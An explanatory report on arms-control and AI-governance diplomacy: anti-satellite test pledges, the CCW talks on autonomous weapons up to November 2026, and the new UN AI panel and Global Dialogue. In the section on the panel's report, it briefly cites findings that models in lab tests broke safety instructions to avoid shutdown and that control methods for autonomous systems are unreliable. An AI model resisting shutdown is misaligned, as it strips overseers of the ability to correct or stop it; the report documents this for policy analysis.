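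Without the resolution, the last four years would probably have looked much the same. The United States had made its promise eight months earlier, and the other three countries had only weak reasons to test. The resolution did give governments an agreed standard to cite if one of them tests again. A Canadian official said the pledges make it easier to call out bad behaviour. This may make the next test somewhat more embarrassing, but there has not yet been a case to show whether it does.

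### A rule that anyone can check

American officials defined a destructive test by its result, the fragments of a broken satellite. Many countries and private companies can track these fragments with radars and telescopes, and nobody seriously disputes who carried out the four tests. In terms of the earlier inspectorate example, the detection rate is close to 100%, with hardly any delay. The resolution therefore hardly needed a verification mechanism, though Iran complained that it had none. However, the evidence appears only after the damage is done.

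The same definition did not restrict most anti-satellite weapons. In *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an American speaker explains that the norm targets behaviour, not technology, and adds, "We're not disarming." A country can keep the pledge and still build and deploy the missiles, or fire one that is meant to miss. It can also jam satellites or put weapons in orbit to attack them.

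A ban on anti-satellite missiles themselves would also have restricted missile defence. Anti-satellite missiles and missile-defence interceptors use the same rocket motors and guidance, and an interceptor with a range of 2,000 km could reach a satellite about 1,000 km up. Inspectors would have had to tell two nearly identical missiles apart. The United States did not want to give up its interceptors and wanted to keep some flexibility in space. An official from an allied country told Sooi that the drafters took this into account when they chose the words "destructive" and "direct-ascent".

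Countries have since moved ahead with weapons that the resolution did not cover. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary acknowledged for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit, and China's test followed a month later. The Chinese expert Sooi interviewed in 2023 had predicted that states would respond to a ban by seeking other weapons with the same strategic value. The resolution probably did not cause this shift, since in 2020 the United States was already accusing Russia of testing an orbital weapon.

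The further measures that the Assembly asked for have not followed. At UN talks in July 2026, some governments suggested a binding ban on destructive tests, while others repeated that a rule about testing was too narrow. The United States has also become less willing to support even general texts. In 2022 the disarmament committee adopted its usual resolution against an arms race in space without a vote. In 2025 the United States insisted on a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings. Late that year, according to the United Nations, the United States was one of three countries that voted against a text on openness in space activities, which 173 supported.

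An AI rule would be as easy to check as one against anti-satellite missile tests only if breaking it left equally visible evidence. A ban on publishing a dangerous model's files might be that easy to check, because anyone could download them, but training such a model in secret would not leave such visible evidence.

### Russia's veto in 2024

In early 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, regardless of who owned them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Russia has joined, already bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. President Vladimir Putin denied that Russia intended to do so.

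The United States and Japan then asked the Security Council to reaffirm the treaty (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*). Their draft went somewhat beyond the treaty by asking states not to develop such weapons and to agree on the need to verify compliance (Arab News, 2024, *Russia vetoes a UN resolution*). On 24 April 2024 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft.

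Russia called the draft politicised and said it should have covered all weapons in space. Before the vote, Russia and China had proposed an amendment to extend it to all such weapons. UN News' *Russia vetoes Security Council draft resolution on a weapon-free outer space* (2024) reports that the amendment received seven votes in favour and seven against, short of the nine it needed to pass. In May the Council split the same way over Russia's own draft, according to UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*.

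Russia was one of nine countries that voted against the Assembly resolution in 2022, which still passed. In the Security Council, Russia's veto was enough to block a text that mostly restated a rule it already accepted. The veto also deepened suspicion. The American ambassador asked why Russia would block the text if it was following the rules. According to the United Nations' account of the Assembly debate on the veto, the American representative called Russia's alternative "a diplomatic façade" and said that Russia already had conventional anti-satellite weapons in orbit.

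The veto does not prove that Russia was planning to break the treaty, since Russia had given similar reasons for opposing the 2022 resolution. Other governments can check whether a satellite has been destroyed, but they could not check Putin's denial, because a satellite carrying a nuclear warhead may look like any other from the ground. To be certain, inspectors would have to examine it before launch, and the Outer Space Treaty gives them no right to do so.

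## Thirteen years of UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva in 2014 and have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty. All 128 member countries have a veto in these talks, whereas only five countries have one in the Security Council, where Russia was able to block a text on nuclear weapons in orbit.

*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The person who switches one on may not know who or what it will strike, or when. A few such weapons are decades old, including warship guns that can fire at incoming missiles by themselves and Israel's Harpy drone, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives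 at it. AI lets a weapon look for less distinctive targets, such as a car or a person.

### A convention that any member can stop

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The convention contains only general provisions, and the limits are in five protocols that states join separately. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties adopted the newest protocol in 2003.

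Each party has a veto because the CCW has long made decisions by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus began as an aspiration and has become a condition for doing anything. Many international forums let a majority settle at least procedural disputes, but the CCW does not.

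If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass with probability 0.99^128, or about 28%. The true odds for an uncontroversial proposal are better, because governments watch each other and most small ones would hesitate to block a text alone. But a single determined objector can still stop a proposal, however many states support it.

### What the experts agreed

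After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 and is open to all of them. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also repeat the requirement that states check that new weapons are lawful. The principles do not ban any weapon, and the major military powers could accept them because they mostly restated existing law.

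In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same text as those that opposed one. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it after each session.

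The draft divided autonomous weapons into two classes. States would prohibit those that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law, for example because nobody can predict or control their effects. They would regulate the rest, for example by limiting the types of target and the area and length of an operation. Human Rights Watch (2026) called this a valuable framework, particularly for its emphasis on the role of people in the use of force. However, the prohibited class consisted largely of weapons that were already unlawful. Article 36, a British campaign group, regretted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

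Definitions were just as contentious. According to Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the main disagreements left after the September 2025 session were what counts as such a system and how to ensure human control over it. The definition affects whether the rules would cover many of the drones used in Ukraine. An operator picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the radio link. Rules limited to weapons that also choose the target would not cover these drones, although a small software change might be enough to bring one within the definition.

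Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew from 42 countries in a joint statement in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the convention among these supporters, just over half of all parties.

The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions, according to diplomatic sources cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over six months. Washington formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the text.

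The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the result as "significantly watered down". Governments also interpreted the agreed elements differently. Turkey accepted the report, but according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to human judgment and control created no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

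### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the parties had to decide at their five-yearly review conference what would follow it. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes an opening proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

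On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on the convention's existing protocols ended without adopting an agenda because Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak. Its main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia also wanted to let any party stop the observers' session if it thought the observers had become political. The United States and other countries objected to these conditions. When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

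Delegates still reached the mandate during the week, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the wording.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
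| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumably a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

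The conference ended just before five in the morning. By about two o'clock, the majority had given up any promise of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", so delegates removed both. In diplomatic usage, a mandate to negotiate implies that states intend to conclude an agreement, whereas they can elaborate a text for years and then decide to treat it as guidelines.

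The final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news site. The parties will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it becomes a binding protocol, also by consensus. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That description has some basis, because the group may now draft a whole instrument, while the 2023 mandate covered only its elements. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed the outcome, though she spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

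Russia had more leverage because it could accept failure. Without an agreement the expert group would have ceased to exist, which would have hurt the countries that wanted rules but not Russia, so the deadline put pressure only on those countries. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no authority to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected a bluff but could not check, and a negotiator who cannot give way is better able to make others concede.

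It is harder to say how much the United States contributed to the collapse. Løvold, whose publisher campaigns for a treaty, blames both countries. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, relays diplomats' view that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. Both accounts may be right. The United States had opposed a binding mandate for months, but it never had to decide whether to block a compromise alone, because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

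### What the main military powers wanted

Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out the positions before the conference. Those positions changed little during the conference.

| Country | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary guidelines, with each state applying existing law; suggested five years to settle a mandate |
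| Russia | Considers existing law sufficient; refused to negotiate |
| China | Expressed support or willingness for a new protocol |
| India | Sided with the American preference for guidelines |
| Israel | Opposed a timetable for a binding instrument |
| Ukraine | Expressed support or willingness for a new protocol |

China's openness commits it to less than it seems. In 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems, meaning those that are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and change their own behaviour through learning. A weapon that can be stopped after launch would fall outside this definition. Few armies would want a weapon that fits it, so China could sign a protocol on these terms and change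 almost nothing. This is the kind of undemanding agreement that Downs and colleagues warned about.

Several American allies were also less committed than the headline numbers suggest. France and Germany were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Yet the Guardian lists both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that resisted a binding law at the conference and argued for a non-binding agreement. France and Germany most likely wanted to start negotiating an instrument without promising in advance that it would bind them. If so, Russia's refusal spared several other governments an awkward choice about whether to accept binding rules.

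### Votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have raised the subject there every year since 2023. The table gives the votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members | 161 | 3 | 13 |
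| 2025 | That the CCW complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Stop Killer Robots (2025) describes the 2025 text, and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports the latest vote. The vote totals hardly moved as the requests became more demanding, which suggests that support was solid. However, the countries voting against the resolution changed. India voted against it in 2023 but has not done so since. The United States voted for it in 2023 and 2024, then against it in 2025 and 2026. Israel also switched to voting against it, after previously abstaining. In October 2026, both voted no, along with Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

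Three weeks before the conference, the United States and Russia were publicly in a minority of five, but neither gave way in Geneva. The resolution was also easy to vote for, because "an instrument" can mean a treaty or a list of recommendations.

The Assembly could have started treaty negotiations itself by majority vote. In 2025 and 2026 the sponsors instead asked the CCW to act, returning the decision to the one forum where Russia could block it. They presumably hoped that a large majority would shame the objectors. The 2024 resolution brought in countries outside the convention, which the CCW could not do. On the last day of the conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over those countries' exclusion from the Geneva negotiations.

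### What armies did in the meantime

The American military set its main rule on autonomy before the talks began. A Pentagon directive of November 2012, updated in 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the directive does not forbid any of them. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

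The war in Ukraine gave both sides a strong reason to automate, because a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to jam. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The same year, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. By October 2026 there were reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, according to Løvold. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already been used, but that no army had deployed them widely.

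Much of the AI in recent wars falls outside the Geneva draft. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used AI to quickly find and propose targets, and people then approve the strikes. The Guardian reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, a figure that Bot Mutiny could not verify. An officer who approves targets at that rate may have only seconds for each, so a rule that requires human involvement could still leave the officer very little to decide.

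Non-binding texts on military AI have also lost American support. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign such a declaration, according to Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*.

There seems to be no public example of a government cancelling or delaying an autonomous weapon because of the talks. Belgium's parliament asked its government in 2018 to keep such weapons out of the Belgian armed forces, but Belgium was not about to build any. Most armies still say they keep a person in charge of lethal decisions, but they have their own reasons for this. Commanders dislike weapons they cannot predict, and early target-recognition software made many mistakes. The talks may have influenced the vocabulary of national policies and probably gave government lawyers an argument to use against their own defence ministries. Without the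 talks, the armies fighting in Ukraine would almost certainly have automated their drones at about the same pace.

The talks might have helped the states that were building the weapons. For thirteen years, their governments could answer critics by pointing to the discussions in Geneva. Some countries that wanted a treaty also held off on starting negotiations elsewhere because they did not want to undermine the ongoing talks.

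### Why stay with the military powers

A treaty on autonomous weapons achieves the most if it covers the countries that make and use them. The CCW's parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine, and they have dealt successfully with a new weapon before. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. The United States cancelled one of its laser programmes that autumn. A Chinese company had been advertising a blinding laser to foreign buyers, and China later stopped making it.

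However, states gave up little by banning blinding lasers. The lasers had few military advantages over rifles, and the Pentagon had already turned against them before the final negotiations. Autonomy is far more useful to an army whose radio links fail under jamming.

Which states join a treaty matters particularly to countries at war. Ukraine and Russia's other neighbours can favour a protocol that would also bind Russia, but they would take a serious risk by joining a treaty that Russia ignored. Some governments that supported a treaty in Geneva might therefore not join one made elsewhere.

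The consensus rule can also protect the majority. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a weak CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. About 50 states rejected it because it would have allowed weapons they had already banned in a separate treaty. If the expert group produces empty guidelines in 2028, the countries that want a treaty can block them in the same way.

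### The landmine precedent

The treaty banning cluster munitions began with a failure much like the one in November 2026. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, the parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Canada had done the same for anti-personnel landmines in 1996, after the CCW produced only partial limits, and governments signed that treaty within 14 months. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions ban, told the Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons within 15 months. A week before the 2026 conference ended, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare for such a process.

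The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither the treaty banning anti-personnel mines nor the one banning cluster munitions. There is some evidence that the treaties still changed American behaviour. The United States stopped producing anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. In 2014 it limited their use to the Korean peninsula, and explained this partly as a move towards joining the mine treaty. It had also largely stopped using cluster munitions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political environment. International trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared.

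Some of this restraint predated the treaties, though. The United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the landmine treaty, and last used them on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. It had also not fought a war in which it badly needed them. The restraint weakened when such a war came in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both weapons heavily there. Some members have also left the treaties. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and within a year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, had left the landmine treaty.

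The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed outside the mine ban treaty but accepted the partial CCW rules of 1996, which require, among other things, that mines be detectable and that armies mark or fence some minefields. So states have used both routes at once for the same weapon, with a strict treaty for those willing to join and a looser one for the rest. The expert group's new mandate does not prevent states from trying this for autonomous weapons.

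A vote in the General Assembly would be a middle course. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, then joined the treaty in 2020. Russia never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. Governments that take this route keep much of what they negotiated with the major powers, but they first need a finished text, and the Geneva conference postponed that until 2028 at the earliest.

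Campaigners changed the behaviour of non-members mainly by making landmines and cluster munitions shameful, and this will be harder with autonomous weapons. Landmines and the injuries they cause are recognisable. But a software update can turn a drone that waits for an operator's command into one that chooses its own targets, and its wreckage may not show which it was doing. A government accused of breaking the rule could say that a person had approved the strike, and outsiders could rarely prove otherwise. Supporters of a separate treaty could partly avoid the problem by banning things that others can see, such as weapons that patrol a populated area for hours without a radio link, but armies with no interest in the treaty would still be free to use them.

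## The new UN bodies on AI and the organisation founded by China

Governments have been quicker to create institutions for civilian AI than to restrict autonomous weapons. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Less than a year later, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found an AI organisation in Shanghai. The UN bodies cannot give states orders or inspect laboratories, and China presents its organisation as a platform for cooperation. If any of these bodies makes states less likely to act alone, it will have to do so by providing shared evidence or a place for governments to talk.

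### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

World leaders promised both UN bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed by consensus, sets out their powers. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with at most two from any one country or employer. They publish an annual report that reviews existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs.

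The resolution gives the panel no right to demand data from companies or governments. It provides no new money, so both bodies depend on the UN's existing resources and on donations. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary. After the first year, the co-chairs must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

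Both bodies are restricted to civilian AI. This restriction presumably made consensus easier, but it excludes autonomous weapons and much of the dispute over chips, since the United States defends its export controls on security grounds.

### Why the United States objected

In August 2025 the United States let the resolution pass without a vote, even though at the same meeting it demanded one on a text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It was the only country to oppose that text. Six months later it demanded a vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

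The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes an earlier vote on military AI, in which the American delegation warned of a regime that would bring "centralized control over a critical technology".

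In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, expects governments to review the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028. They could use the review to begin negotiating a legal instrument on AI, or they could close both new UN bodies.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee, whom it accused of close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but asked the panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

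### What the panel reported

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, less than five months after its members were appointed. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The other members include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. The panel's members said they broadly agreed with the findings, though none had to endorse every point.

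The panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. According to one study the panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel also reported that there is a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

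The panel found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel has even less access than those experts because it depends on published research. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make decisions but may get it too late to act.

It also acknowledged that research cannot yet show whether AI's productivity gains on particular tasks would add up across a whole economy, or how much AI raises the risk of a man-made pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence on whether they work.

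The report was less neutral about the UN itself. It assumes that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for cross-border risks on this scale, and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Washington disagrees with most other governments about the UN's role in AI, and the panel had little need to take a position on it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also lists an early critique by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues, who argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

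### Whether shared evidence narrows disputes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988 to review research on global warming, is the usual model for a scientific panel on AI. It published its first report in 1990, and two years later governments adopted the treaty under which they still negotiate. The report gave the negotiators a shared starting point, but public concern was already high, so they would probably have met without it. The treaty also did not bind any country to a specific cut in emissions.

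Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve each summary line by line and by consensus. In 2021 Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and the United States, among others, accepted a sentence calling it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. These governments cannot easily deny that in later negotiations. Among diplomats, at least, the dispute over whether people are causing climate change has narrowed a great deal.

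Governments have not settled who should bear the cost of cutting emissions. In 2014 they removed figures from a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that sorted emissions by countries' income, because the groupings might have affected who had to make cuts. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report that governments had requested three years earlier. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now over 60% higher than in 1990.

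Laboratory games that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012 suggest that evidence about where a dangerous threshold lies helps cooperation more than evidence about how large the loss would be. Players could keep their money or pay into a common fund, and all of them lost heavily if the fund fell below a threshold. Most groups raised enough when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it lay within a range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

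The panel can report that methods for controlling AI are unreliable, but no research shows how capable AI would have to be for this to become disastrous. Each government can therefore hope that one more generation of models will be safe.

Governments do not approve the AI panel's text, which is partly why the panel works much faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments take five to seven years. But without that approval, no government has formally accepted the panel's findings, so a government that dislikes them can ignore them without contradicting itself.

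Many disputes over AI are also not about scientific facts. Washington and Beijing largely agree on what an advanced chip can do, but disagree about who should have it. Better evidence could even sharpen that dispute. Evidence that AI agents will soon do weeks of skilled work unaided, for example, would give the United States more reason to withhold chips and China more reason to want them. Evidence of a danger to both countries would have the opposite effect, because it would give them a common interest. Of the panel's findings, those on loss of control are the most likely to have that effect, if governments come to believe them. But they would not show whether a particular rival was secretly training a forbidden model.

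### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It evidently preferred attending a meeting it considered illegitimate to letting others meet without it.

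The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified. These are that AI has great promise if governments weigh it against the risks, that large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist between countries, that AI must respect human rights and protect children, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. Both supporters and opponents of American chip controls could accept all four. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion later that month, where some experts saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI rules and others found it abstract.

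Participants broadly agreed but had different priorities. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Only governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and manage AI themselves) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Capacity-building matters to many developing countries because they fear depending on technology and rules made by others. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Oweke explains that these governments have struggled to change international tax and debt arrangements designed by richer countries, and want a say over AI before its rules become difficult to change. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq called for "full inclusion of developing countries in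 shaping the future of AI governance" on behalf of the Group of 77 developing countries and China when the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue.

China agrees, and has urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It describes the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and wants each country to be free to develop AI in its own way, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. This position suits China because it can often count on support from developing countries in the Assembly, and the UN's AI bodies have no power to examine its laboratories or companies.

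European governments care more about how the bodies work. The European Union has pressed for the panel to be scientifically independent and for companies, researchers and campaigners to be included in the Dialogue. In Geneva, its representative warned against a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by weakening their rules.

The Dialogue produced one modest idea that might help in a dispute, Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains this as shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Two governments arguing about an accident would then at least use the same definitions. Chatham House accepts that the process cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful to other countries.

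### The divided vote of November 2026

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. The United States sponsored the March resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, China sponsored the July resolution on capacity-building, and each supported the other's text. Both resolutions were mild, but they show that the rivals could agree on general language at the time.

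In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the UN's release, *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure of 47 brings the total to 183 countries, the same as in a vote on dust storms at that meeting.

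The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development, and supports the panel and the Dialogue. According to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, it also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Most of the governments that voted against it had earlier supported the same two UN bodies, so their reasons need explaining.

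| Country | Position | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text favours particular technologies and approaches | Substance |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to steer another UN digital process before talks on it have begun | Procedure |
| Britain | Against | The text lacks consensus | Procedure |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural concerns | Procedure |
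| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue | Substance |
| Mexico | For | Wants the existing mandates of the two bodies respected | Procedure |
| Cuba | For | Developing countries need a real role in making the technology and its rules | Substance |

The other process in the Irish complaint is most likely the review of the Global Digital Compact. Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate anything. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, also accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions, above all on sharing technology and development aid. The accusation may be partly true. A government that does not want to promise technology to poorer countries will find it easier to criticise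 the procedure than to refuse openly.

The European objection still seems mostly sincere, because EU members had welcomed both bodies when the Assembly created them and again when it appointed the panel. The sponsor probably mattered too. Since the invasion of Ukraine, many governments have been reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success, and North Korea's support will not have reassured them. According to a UN General Assembly record of the committee's votes in 2025, only the United States and Argentina voted against a text on digital technology that year. Most of the 57 countries that opposed the Russian draft were therefore objecting to this text or its sponsor, not to the UN discussing technology.

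The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved at that meeting, so holding a vote was not unusual. But 57 votes against is a lot for this committee, where a text on international trade passed by 134 votes to 3. The 79 votes in favour came from only 41% of the UN's members, and the draft passed because abstentions do not count. The Assembly still agrees on easier matters, such as the resolution from Tajikistan it adopted in August 2026, which created an international day of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

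The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December. If it passes by a similar margin, it could weaken the panel and the Dialogue. Both bodies began with consensus support, and countries that opposed the draft may now associate them with Russia's campaign. The vote also came just before the consultations on common priorities, where the Dialogue's co-chairs will need agreement from the same governments that split over the draft.

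### The organisation in Shanghai

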